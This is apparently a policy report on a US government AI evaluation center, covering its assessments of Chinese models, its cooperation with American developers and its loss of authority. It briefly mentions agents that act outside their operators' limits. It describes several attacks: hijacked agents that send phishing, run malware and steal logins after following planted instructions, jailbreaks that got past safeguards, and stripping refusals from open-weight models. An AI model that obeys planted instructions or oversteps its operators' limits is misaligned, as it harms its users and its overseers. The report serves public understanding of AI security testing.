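The center has published six assessments of named AI models since June 2025, all of them Chinese. Its staff have also tested American models, including some that had not yet been released. Most of what the public knows about those tests comes from the companies or from comparison figures in the reports on Chinese models.

### DeepSeek, September 2025

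On 30 September 2025, the center released an evaluation of DeepSeek's models, the first of the evaluations of Chinese models that the AI Action Plan called for. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the staff used 19 benchmarks to compare three DeepSeek models (R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. Some of the benchmarks were public, and the center had built others privately with universities and federal agencies.

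The best American model beat V3.1, the best DeepSeek model, on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks. The scores below are percentages of tasks solved, taken from a table that CAISI published in December 2025 with its evaluation of another Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking.

| Benchmark | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | gpt-oss | DeepSeek V3.1 |
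|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench: exploiting known software flaws | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 | 36.7 |
| Cybench: hacking challenges | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 40.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing software bugs | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 54.8 |
| MMLU-Pro: general knowledge | 89.8 | 90.2 | 85.5 | 89.0 |
| GPQA: graduate-level science | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 | 79.3 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025: competition mathematics | 91.9 | 66.7 | 72.9 | 77.6 |

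DeepSeek did much worse on security. In hijacking tests, agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely to follow planted instructions than agents built on American frontier models. In the simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. When the staff used a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

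The center published its first measure of Chinese state narratives in AI models' answers. Its staff asked each model politically sensitive questions (190, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*) and looked for inaccurate or misleading claims that the Chinese Communist Party promotes. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many of these claims as the American models did.

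In the December evaluation, the center described its scoring more fully. Each question comes with a list of party talking points, and a model's score is the average percentage of them that its answers agree with. If a question had four talking points and an answer repeated one, it would score 25%. Kimi K2 Thinking scored about 26% in Chinese, as high as R1-0528, but only 7% in English and very little in Spanish or Arabic. A company in Madrid could use Kimi K2 Thinking for months without noticing any censorship. (The center had added questions by then, so these scores are not comparable with those from September.)

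By this definition, a model that refuses to discuss a subject would seem to score zero, although such refusals are a familiar form of censorship. The center has published no equivalent test for American government narratives, and its charter does not require one.

The center found that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's V3.1 for similar performance on the 13 benchmarks that measured cost. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies that model as GPT-5-mini. Downloads of DeepSeek models from sharing platforms had meanwhile risen by nearly 1,000% since January 2025. Downloads are a crude measure of use, because a company can download a model once and serve it to many people.

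### Objections to the DeepSeek comparison

Lutnick said the evaluation showed "that American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". The table supports his claim on hacking, but V3.1 was within about a point of the best American model in general knowledge, and it beat Opus 4 in science and mathematics. The evaluators were more careful, calling their findings preliminary and limited to the areas they had tested, according to Daily Security Review.

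The result also depends on the choice of American model. A company that wants to run a model on its own computers needs one with open weights, which anyone can download. Of the four American models, only gpt-oss had them. V3.1 outscored gpt-oss on six of the eight benchmarks in the December table, losing only the two in cybersecurity, so a firm choosing between them would have drawn a different conclusion from these numbers than Lutnick did. gpt-oss is much smaller, though, so it costs less to run. The center's choice to compare each country's best models is still defensible, because its charter asks it to assess the state of international competition.

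NIST's summary says DeepSeek's models cost more than "comparable U.S. models", but supports this with only one, GPT-5-mini. The comparison was useful to customers because anyone could buy GPT-5-mini, but it doesn't show that American models were cheaper in general. A company running DeepSeek on its own hardware pays for machines and electricity instead of the developer's listed price.

The hijacking figure is also hard to interpret, because NIST's summary gives only the ratio. A ratio of 12 could mean 12% against 1%, or 60% against 5%. An agent that follows 12% of planted instructions is dangerous, but a developer might contain it by limiting what it can do without approval. An agent that follows 60% of them is close to unusable for any task that involves reading emails from strangers.

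A model can also behave differently from the service offered through an app or website. A company that hosts a model can add filters that block dangerous requests or remove politically awkward answers. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) says that the center ran this later test on Chinese models it had downloaded to its own cloud servers. It warns that the developers' hosted services might give different results, especially on security and safeguards. DeepSeek's app could therefore be safer than the model itself, more censored, or both. NIST also lists no finding on what DeepSeek does with the data users send it, which many companies would ask about first.

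The charter required the center to look for backdoors in adversaries' systems, but NIST does not mention one in its key findings. This omission is weak evidence that none exists, since ordinary tests tend to miss backdoors.

### DeepSeek V4 Pro and the eight-month gap

On 1 May 2026 the center published an evaluation of DeepSeek's next major model, V4 Pro. CAISI called it the most capable Chinese model it had tested and estimated it was about eight months behind the American frontier. In its technical report, DeepSeek put V4 Pro roughly level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old.

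To get from test scores to months, the center used item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for scoring exams. It treats each AI model as a student and each task as an exam question. Model *i* has an ability θᵢ and task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. The staff estimated abilities and difficulties together from the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, and plotted each model's ability against its release date. V4 Pro's estimated ability was about the same as that of GPT-5, which was eight months old.

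On the center's scale, every 400 points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. V4 Pro scored 800, and GPT-5.5, the best American model in the comparison, scored 1,260. The 460-point difference makes GPT-5.5's odds about 14 times as high. If V4 Pro has a 50% chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 should have about a 93% chance.

The center had argued for this general approach in NIST AI 800-3, its report on statistics. As NIST summarizes it, evaluators should explicitly adopt a statistical model for analyzing their results. One advantage is that critics can see the assumptions. Here the center assumes that each AI model has a single general ability, which fits V4 Pro rather badly. V4 Pro scored within three points of GPT-5.5 on all three mathematics tests but solved 32% of the hacking challenges against GPT-5.5's 71%, and the "eight months" figure averages over that difference.

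Random error affects the estimated lag less than the choice of benchmarks, which can shift it by half a year, as DeepSeek's own estimate shows. The center gives V4 Pro's score a margin of 28 points either way. If GPT-5 also scored near 800, the American frontier rose by about 460 points in roughly eight months, or nearly 60 a month, so 28 points equal about two weeks of progress.

The center has the stronger case in that disagreement, though not a decisive one. It committed to its set of benchmarks before seeing the results, while DeepSeek chose which ones to report. Two of the center's tests also used non-public tasks, so the answers were less likely to be in a model's training data. In one of them, PortBench, a model must rewrite a program in another programming language. V4 Pro scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%, although the two were only five points apart on the public SWE-bench Verified.

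But outsiders cannot check a private test, and some of the center's results were based on limited data. It ran V4 Pro on only part of the hacking benchmark and estimated the full score. Abstract reasoning counted for a fifth of the total, yet only one of the report's nine benchmarks covered it. The center left abstract reasoning out when it tested GLM-5.2 two months later, so the overall scores in the two reports are not fully comparable.

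This time DeepSeek did well on price. The center compared V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model it found that was neither much weaker on public tests nor much more expensive per token (a short piece of text, the unit that developers charge for). V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53% less to 41% more. The center counted only tasks that both models solved, so the comparison left out money spent on failed tasks. The center deserves credit for publishing a finding that was awkward for a department that promotes American AI. The May evaluation did not cover hijacking, jailbreaks or state narratives, so it could not show whether DeepSeek had fixed the weaknesses of 2025.

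### GLM-5.2

The center returned to security in July 2026, when it published an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Beijing company Z.ai. It found that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released in June. Overall, the model matched GPT-5.2, which was then about six months old, and at hacking it matched Opus 4.6, which was about four months old.

| Benchmark (score in %) | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
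|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: building attacks on a browser component | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive: hacking challenges | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench: rewriting programs | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| GPQA: graduate-level science | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |

The staff tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks, and none worked on GLM-5.2. They then used an automated system that repeatedly generates new attacks for a particular model. GLM-5.2 withstood more of these than other open-weight models, but fewer than the American models. The automated test was a small sample, with only one malicious task and one way of delivering it. Still, these results make it hard to treat DeepSeek's weakness in 2025 as typical of Chinese models.

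GLM-5.2's safeguards depended on how a request was worded. It refused most of 30 openly malicious questions about hacking, but none of ten practical tasks that involved building working attacks and contained no malicious wording. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models, and in more detail. The center scored whether the model complied and how much detail it gave, but not whether its answers were correct, so the biology test did not measure how useful those answers would be to an attacker.

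To measure the American models' capability, the center switched off their outer safeguards, such as filters that screen requests, so that refusals would not lower the scores. To measure their security, it switched the filters on, as they would be for the public. It added no filters to the Chinese models, because someone who downloads one would not have any by default. These choices are sensible, but they mean that the safeguard results compare American models with filters to Chinese models without them. The results are also a lower bound on the danger of the Chinese models, because anyone who runs an open-weight model can strip out its tendency to refuse, and the center did not test versions altered in this way.

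The staff used a prompt written by Z.ai when they tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics, and the scores were 5% to 10% lower without it. Their use of the prompt is one sign that they did not neglect the Chinese model or try to make it look weak.

### Kimi K3, tested with the British

Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind Kimi K2 Thinking, released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. The center and Britain's AI Security Institute tested it together and reported on 23 July, in the gap between the two dates. In UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the model scored 32% on ExploitBench, against 24% for GLM-5.2. (GLM-5.2 had scored 21.4% in the center's own report six days earlier, a reminder that the setup of a test can shift a score by a few points.)

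ExploitBench gives partial credit for steps toward a working attack. The last step is running any code the attacker chooses on the victim's machine. Kimi K3 did not reach that step in any of the 41 tasks, while the best American models reached it in an average of 20.

The testers also used The Last Ones, a simulated company network with about 20 machines. A full attack on it has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 to step 11 and the best American models to step 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The testers concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks on its own if someone directs it and gives it a way in. The simulation had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so it could not show how the model would do against a company with a security team.

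Moonshot's hosting arrangements limited the testers to a few cyber evaluations, and their estimate of Kimi K3's overall cyber ability is based only on ExploitBench. That seems a reasonable trade-off for finishing the assessment within a week of the model's release. The assessment gave defenders a few days' notice before anyone could download the model.

### GLM-5.3

Z.ai released GLM-5.3 on 14 August. On 17 September, the center published an assessment that rated GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model, according to Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. They work at Anthropic, which sells competing models, and their own conclusions were more alarming. They found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, and they compared its ability to build complete attacks with that of Mythos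 Preview, whose release Anthropic had restricted in the spring.

Anthropic has a commercial reason to describe a free rival as dangerous, but its finding on safeguards fits what the center had found in GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. The comparison with Mythos Preview is more doubtful. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, put GLM-5.3 six or seven months behind the best closed models. Six or seven months before August is January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

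The center's rating does not settle this, because a model can lead other open-weight models and still be well behind closed ones. The assessment also covered only hacking, not GLM-5.3's help with biology or its treatment of political questions.

Other testers' estimates of the gap are close to the center's. Britain's AISI ran its own cyber tests on GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro and put open-weight models four to seven months behind. All these estimates are based on models that companies have released or at least announced. If American developers hold stronger models back, as they did with Mythos Preview for a time, the real gap between the countries' laboratories may be larger. The public gap matters more to defenders, because they can use it to estimate roughly how long they have before anyone can download a model with abilities that companies now restrict with filters.

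### What is known about tests of American models

The center continued to work with OpenAI and Anthropic after June 2025, and that September each company published an account of the results. OpenAI said the center's staff found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. The staff combined the flaws with a hijacking attack. The combined attack worked about half the time and could have let an attacker take over the session and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day.

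Anthropic gave American and British testers access to its safeguards, including early versions. Among other things, the testers found a jailbreak that disguised harmful text and worked on almost any request. Anthropic said it had redesigned part of its defenses in response.

These may be the center's most useful results, because a company repaired something within days. They are also the hardest to check, because the companies wrote the accounts after fixing the problems and chose what to include. A flaw that a company disputed or decided not to fix would probably not have appeared in either account.

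In May 2026 the center signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that they cover testing before and after release, and joint research. By then the center had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit Lutnick's directions and the AI Action Plan. The new agreements also support testing in classified environments and sharing information with the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of agencies that the center convenes on AI and national security. The classified testing goes somewhat beyond the June 2025 charter, in which Lutnick put the center in charge of unclassified evaluations only.

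CDO Magazine also reports that the agency said it had completed more than 40 evaluations of frontier models, some of them unreleased. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing what counts as one evaluation. The 2025 DeepSeek report could count as one, as three (for the DeepSeek models) or as seven (for every model in it). It is also unclear whether the total includes the institute's work before the renaming. However the evaluations are counted, the center had published only a minority of them by May 2026.

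The center's reports on Chinese models are better evidence of what it can do with American ones. To assess GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, the center also tested versions of Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with their outer safeguards switched off. The public cannot get these versions, so Anthropic and OpenAI must have cooperated. The center published the scores in its GLM-5.2 report, and readers have to look in the appendix for its measurement of Mythos Preview's hacking ability.

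Under a memorandum with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the federal government, the center will also support evaluations at the procurement stage for USAi, a platform that gives agencies access to AI models. Agencies could use the results to choose between products even if the results were never published.

### Why the public record is a poor guide to effort

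The center's publications alone would suggest that it spends nearly all its time on China. In June 2026, after press reports that the government had told the center to stop publishing its findings, Senator Budd's office (2026) defended the center's public work in a letter. The letter cited two of the center's publications, both about DeepSeek.

The published assessments are a biased sample of the center's work, however, because the center can usually download a Chinese model and publish the results without asking anyone, while its agreements with American developers allow for confidential results. The list of assessments therefore doesn't show how much time the center spends on American models. Assessing a Chinese model also involves testing American ones, because the staff must run several of them to measure how far behind the Chinese model is.

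Some of the secrecy protects users. If the center had published the flaws in ChatGPT Agent before OpenAI fixed them, it would have given attackers a method that worked half the time. This reason for secrecy is weaker once a company has fixed the flaws, and it does not apply to capability scores. The institute published both scores and weaknesses for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024.

Britain's institute still does this. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, the institute reported that its experts had found a jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but the institute also reported that a configuration problem had kept it from checking the final version. So a government tester can publicly criticize an American model and still work with its developer.

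The center has published no comparable assessment of an American model since the renaming, even when the government was deciding whether to lift export controls on one. Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026), in *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*, reported on 1 July that the Commerce Department, the center's parent, was lifting controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. NIST's list of the center's publications includes no assessment of either model.

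## Did the government's capacity to assess frontier AI survive?

Most of this capacity survived. After the renaming in June 2025, the center kept the institute's budget, its agreements with companies and its place inside NIST, and it later gained access to more companies' models. The serious setbacks came in 2026, when the White House removed a new director after four days, gave other agencies the lead in classified tests of AI models' hacking ability, and told the center to stop publishing its model reviews.

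Capacity here has five parts: access to models, skilled staff and leaders, money, authority within the government, and freedom to publish. An office can have some of these without the others. For example, a team with good access and good staff can measure a model accurately even if no one in the government plans to use the results.

### Access to models

According to CyberScoop, OpenAI and Anthropic kept working with the center after the renaming, and OpenAI said its partnership had grown to cover newer products, including its AI agents. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026, which Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called a sharp change for a White House that had put rapid innovation first. The center can now ask for models from more developers than the institute could.

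The Commerce Department announced the new agreements on 5 May. Reuters reported in *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) that the announcement had disappeared from the department's website by the following Monday. The link first led to an error message and later to the center's site. The department did not explain why.

Deleting a web page does not cancel an agreement. OpenAI and Anthropic were evidently still cooperating with the center that summer, when it tested their models without outer safeguards for its GLM-5.2 report. Those tests do not show whether the three newer partners have given the center any unreleased models.

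Some evidence also suggests that the center is making less use of its access than its British counterpart. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a July 2026 analysis by the AI policy publication Transformer, examined the documents that developers release to describe a new model and its safety tests. OpenAI's documents for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that Britain's AI Security Institute found, but none that the center found. In September 2025, both companies had credited American testers with finding flaws. The center may have found less in 2026, or it may have asked the companies not to publish its findings. The comparison can't show which, because the companies choose what to include in these documents.

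### Staff and leadership

The institute lost its director in February 2025, before the renaming, and the center has struggled to keep one since. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became director in April 2026, but the White House removed him four days into the job. Transformer says people attributed the removal partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic, which had refused to drop its limits on military use of its models.

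His successor, Chris Fall, who had run the Department of Energy's Office of Science, left after three months. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 20 July that he was resigning. Johnson's *Director of Commerce AI standards office out after three months* says the Commerce Department confirmed the resignation but gave no details. Arvind Raman, NIST's director, has been acting head since.

The technical staff seem to be in better shape. Transformer reports that people in the field widely think the center has some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, including its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, who once led work on aligning models at OpenAI. But Britain's institute has more than three times as many staff. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story of 8 November carried by ABC News, reports that others have left the center but does not give a number.

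Testing continued without a permanent director. The center published its assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.3 in September, two months after Fall left. A director probably matters more for persuading other officials to use the results than for the testing itself.

### Money

The renaming did not cut the center's budget. The center received $10 million in fiscal year 2026, as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. It also has a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for upgrading government technology. Transformer puts this year's total at about $15 million by spreading the loan over two years.

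The AP puts the center's budget at about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, while Transformer says the British body has almost six times the center's funding. The AP leaves out the loan, which explains most of the difference. Eight times $10 million is $80 million, and six times $15 million is $90 million, so both comparisons probably use roughly the same British budget.

The center deals with more companies than the institute did and also has tasks from Trump's AI Action Plan, so even a constant budget would buy less testing. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a House committee in July that the center "can certainly benefit from more resources", because the experts it needs can easily earn more in industry. His testimony makes it harder to argue that the whole administration wants to underfund the center.

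### Executive Order 14409

The largest change in authority came on 2 June 2026, almost exactly a year after Lutnick's announcement, when Trump signed Executive Order 14409. In the text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, he gave three agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to set up a new process for testing how well AI models can hack. The three are the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks. The process has five parts:

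1. **Benchmarking.** The agencies develop classified tests of models' advanced cyber capabilities.
2. **Threshold.** They decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
3. **Designation.** The NSA's director determines which models qualify, after consulting the National Cyber Director (the president's adviser on cybersecurity), the science adviser, CISA's director and, where appropriate, others in the defense department.
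4. **Early access.** A developer can give the government a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners.
5. **Trusted partners.** The developer and the government choose together which organizations get the model early, so that they can use it to strengthen the defenses of critical infrastructure.

Developers take part voluntarily. Trump added that this part of the order does not authorize a mandatory license for new models. An earlier draft reportedly allowed the government 90 days. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, reports in *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) that Trump rejected that version because he feared it would stifle innovation.

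The order does not mention the center. The three agencies must consult the Commerce Secretary, acting through NIST's director, when they design the process, but Commerce is not among those the NSA's director consults about a particular model. In another section, Trump told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse with the NSA and CISA for finding and patching software flaws, and Commerce has no part in that either.

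This is formally compatible with the charter, under which the center leads only *unclassified* evaluations, but the two roles overlap in practice because the center already tested models for hacking ability, sometimes under agreements that allow classified work. Lutnick had promised industry a primary point of contact, but a developer with a powerful new model might now reasonably ask whether to call the center or the NSA. Some officials complained to The Wall Street Journal that Trump had assigned a new group to do what the center was already doing. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarizes the Journal's story, which described the order as a win for Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross.

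There is a good case for classified cyber tests. A test is more realistic if it includes flaws that software companies have not yet fixed, and nobody should publish a list of those. The NSA also knows more than NIST about how skilled attackers work. But Trump's process covers only cyber capabilities, not whether models can help with biological or chemical weapons or whether agents act outside their operators' limits.

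### How much influence the center has

The government restricted access to frontier models without waiting for the new process. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, Commerce's export-control bureau told Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. According to the Brennan Center, the bureau apparently acted because another company had warned of a loophole in the models' restrictions on finding software vulnerabilities.

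The center belongs to the same department and seems to have tested the technology only days earlier. Transformer reports that officials also briefed Fall on the technology's technical capabilities, but that the center's evaluations appear to have had little influence. It attributes the outcome to a struggle among people close to the president, including Bessent, the White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, and David Sacks, the former AI czar. The center also played only a minor part in the decision to delay OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and then approve it.

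This is weak evidence that the center has *lost* authority. Nobody had to act on the institute's findings either, and in 2024 the government faced no comparable decision that those findings could have influenced. The government has since begun to intervene in model releases, and the center has gained little say in how the government intervenes.

Johnson gives a more favorable account. In July he called the center "a key hub" for assessing threats from AI and wrote that the White House had elevated its work to one of the main ways of determining which models represent a large jump in capability. Both accounts could be right if officials use the center's measurements to learn what a model can do and then decide on other grounds how to respond.

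### Reporting to the White House

By October, control of the center was in question. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report from the news site The Information that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the center to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. The Information's source, a White House official, attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. A senior Commerce official emphasized instead to The Information that Lutnick himself had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to co-manage the center six months earlier.

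If that is right, Cairncross had been invited to help run the center well before the order and the instruction to stop publishing. His involvement would then be less of an intrusion than it looks from outside, but it would also mean that Commerce had begun to lose control of the center by April.

In the AP's November story, two former government officials said the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. They spoke anonymously to protect current staff from repercussions, and the White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about the center. The two stories are consistent, but all the sources are unnamed, and neither story establishes that the three officials have moved. An informal arrangement would also be hard for outsiders to verify, because the center could remain part of NIST on the organization chart.

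Critics told the AP that politics might affect decisions about cybersecurity and bioweapons, and that the White House might alter or mute the center's findings to please the technology industry. Others argued that being closer to Trump could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. No altered finding has come to light, and the center's budget has not changed.

The center was never legally independent, since it is an office within a department run by a political appointee. Its findings were protected mostly by its distance from the White House. Testers in a measurement agency have few reasons to care whether a result embarrasses someone at the White House, and they may have more if they work there themselves.

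Other officials besides Kratsios and Cairncross can also claim authority over the subject. In early October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies, CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reported. He also made Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, his AI czar.

### What the center stopped publishing

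The Wall Street Journal reported on 9 June 2026 that administration officials had told the center to pause its public reports on AI models while the government implemented the new order. According to Gizmodo's summary, the Journal's unnamed sources said Cairncross was one of the officials who gave the instruction. They expected the center to keep testing models internally and sharing its work with other agencies.

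The Journal linked the directive to growing fear that people could use advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, for cyberattacks or to develop biological weapons. The White House gave no public reason. Its spokeswoman, Liz Huston, told the Journal only that carrying out Trump's AI agenda was "a whole-of-government effort".

Five months later the AP wrote that the center "has stopped publishing its research", but NIST's list of the center's publications contradicts this. The table divides the center's output into work from before and after the Journal's report.

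| Type of publication | June 2025 to 9 June 2026 | After 9 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports devoted to an American model | None | None |
| Assessments of Chinese models | Three | Three |
| Results on Chinese state narratives | In September and December 2025, but not in May 2026 | None |
| Guidance on testing and security | Several drafts and reports | Incident practices in October, draft on uplift in November |

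Any pause in the assessments of Chinese models was short. CAISI (2026) finished testing GLM-5.2 on 8 July and released the results on 17 July, less than six weeks after the Journal's story and two weeks before the order's deadline for the new testing process. The assessment of Kimi K3 followed within a week and that of GLM-5.3 in September. The center published these three assessments faster than its first three, which took seven months.

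The AP's claim is easier to defend if "research" means reports on American models, which matter most to anyone who wants to know whether the leading developers' products are safe. But the center had published no such report under its new name before June 2026. The last one was the institute's test of OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, when Biden was still president. The gap in reports on American models therefore began before the renaming and the directive, so neither can be its original cause. The directive may have prolonged the gap, but outsiders would not know if the center had planned to publish a report on an American model in the summer of 2026.

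American models still appear as comparisons in the center's reports, and the GLM-5.2 report names them. In the text of the Kimi K3 assessment, which came out six days later, UK AISI and CAISI gave only averages for "the most cyber-capable U.S. models". They also reported that four publicly released closed-weight models had completed a simulated attack on a company network, one in six of ten attempts and another in seven, but did not name the models. The lack of names could reflect caution after the directive, British preferences, or haste.

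Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, made a narrower complaint than the AP's. In a letter to Lutnick on 13 August, Khanna (2026) objected that the center no longer published results on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. He was right that it had stopped publishing them. CAISI's GLM-5.2 report covered capabilities, safeguards and security, but not state narratives.

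The June directive cannot explain why that gap began, though, because the center had already left the subject out of its 1 May evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro. The center may have dropped the test to save time, or it may still run the test and keep the results private. Khanna asked for an answer by 1 September on whether the center would test future Chinese models for this.

### Is secrecy justified?

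Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, was the first member of Congress known to have objected to the directive. In a letter on 26 June, he asked Cairncross and Kratsios to let the center publish its research "to the extent possible", and he sent copies to Lutnick, Bessent and the NSA's director, among others. His office's press release four days later, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), worded the request more strongly than the letter.

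Budd argued that open findings help other researchers and strengthen American AI. He supported the government's efforts to secure infrastructure and wanted the NSA and the center to work together. The center published its GLM-5.2 report three weeks after his letter, but nobody has shown that he prompted its release.

He also read the executive order as letting the NSA's director decide when to share the classified assessments with developers and researchers. The wording is ambiguous. Trump tells the agencies to set a threshold for covered models and to share assessments "as appropriate", then gives "such a determination" to the NSA's director, which more naturally means deciding whether a model is covered. On either reading, the sentence concerns the new classified tests. The order doesn't forbid the center to publish its own unclassified work, so the pause was a separate decision by officials.

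Officials could have had a better reason to withhold scores than the general fear of misuse, since published scores could help reveal the NSA's secret threshold for designating a model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the threshold corresponds to solving 60% of the tasks in a public hacking test, and that the center publishes a score of 57% for a model the government does not designate and 62% for one it does. Anyone who learns of both decisions can work out that the threshold lies between the two scores, and a developer who wanted to avoid the process could aim just below it. This would explain why reports on Chinese models resumed, since their developers do not submit them for designation. It fits less well with the center's decision to publish scores for named American models in July.

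The more general argument, that a public report helps attackers choose a tool, is weak for models already on the market, because attackers can try those themselves. A hospital or small bank that wants to know its risk usually cannot run its own tests. The argument is stronger for a model that only a few organizations have.

Britain faces similar risks but publishes much more. Its AISI names the American models it reports on, and MLex reported that the agents in the incident AISI disclosed in August ran on OpenAI and Anthropic models. Both companies are American, so the British government had less reason to worry about embarrassing one of its own companies. But AISI depends on the same voluntary access, and the companies have not withdrawn that access because of what it publishes.

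The rules are also secret. To settle a records lawsuit by the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project, the government agreed in September to produce documents about its voluntary testing framework. Cairncross's office later declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Keeping test scores secret may protect someone, but it is harder to justify hiding how the framework works.

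### Four views of what survived

Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation said in June 2025 that the institute's core mission had continued under a new name. On this view, the government kept the capacity by giving it a politically safer label. Three of the five parts of that capacity support him, since the center has wider access than the institute had, the same basic budget, and skilled testers. But the new name did not save Collin Burns, a director whose former employer the White House disliked, which suggests that it doesn't offer much protection. Carson was also judging an announcement, a year before the order and the directive.

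Others think that the capacity survived but now serves different ends. Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) argued that the new name signaled new priorities. Stanciuc (2026), in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*, called the renaming "more than cosmetic" and said the emphasis had moved from safety to standards and innovation. The center's charter supports this view, as do its published assessments, all of which concern Chinese models. Even the center's defenders in Congress emphasize this role. Budd praised the center for exposing DeepSeek's weaknesses, and Khanna complained that it was doing too little about Chinese propaganda.

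But the institute had also spent much of its testing effort on hacking and biology, so the testing has changed less than the official mission. The center's October guidance on agents that breach their operators' limits would have fit under the old name. The only kind of result that has clearly disappeared, on Chinese state narratives, was part of the new competitive mission.

A third position is that the capacity moved to the security agencies. The officials who complained to the Journal about duplicated work came close to saying this, and the Brennan Center notes that the order leaves Commerce with only a consultative role in the classified process. This is an accurate reading of the order for cyber testing, but it is less clear that the agencies can do the work. The Brennan Center reports that CISA has lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials, that a political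 purge hit the NSA's leadership in 2025, and that the Treasury lacks the expertise to lead on AI risks in general.

If the Brennan Center is right, Trump transferred the responsibility for assessing models but little of the ability to do it, and the new process may still need the center's testers. In October, Reuters still described the center as having a role in the administration's framework for testing models before deployment, and the NSA and CISA wrote that month's guidance with it. The agencies' own tests are secret, so they could be much better than the Brennan Center expects or barely running.

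The harshest view is that the administration has hollowed out the government's capacity to assess frontier AI. Gizmodo's headline said the White House had defanged CAISI, and Khanna wrote that CAISI could not keep the stable leadership its mission required. The Brennan Center describes a "gutting of agencies", but its evidence concerns CISA and the NSA, not CAISI. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, quoted by the AP, stressed the need for nonpartisan or bipartisan experts, a concern about independence more than ability.

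The loss of two directors in four months supports this view, as does the lack of credit to the center in the companies' 2026 documents. But the work the center still does is strong evidence against the view, because an office without real capacity could not have helped assess Kimi K3 within a week of its release. The evidence better fits Transformer's own verdict that the center "isn't under threat" but that the administration has "sidelined" it.

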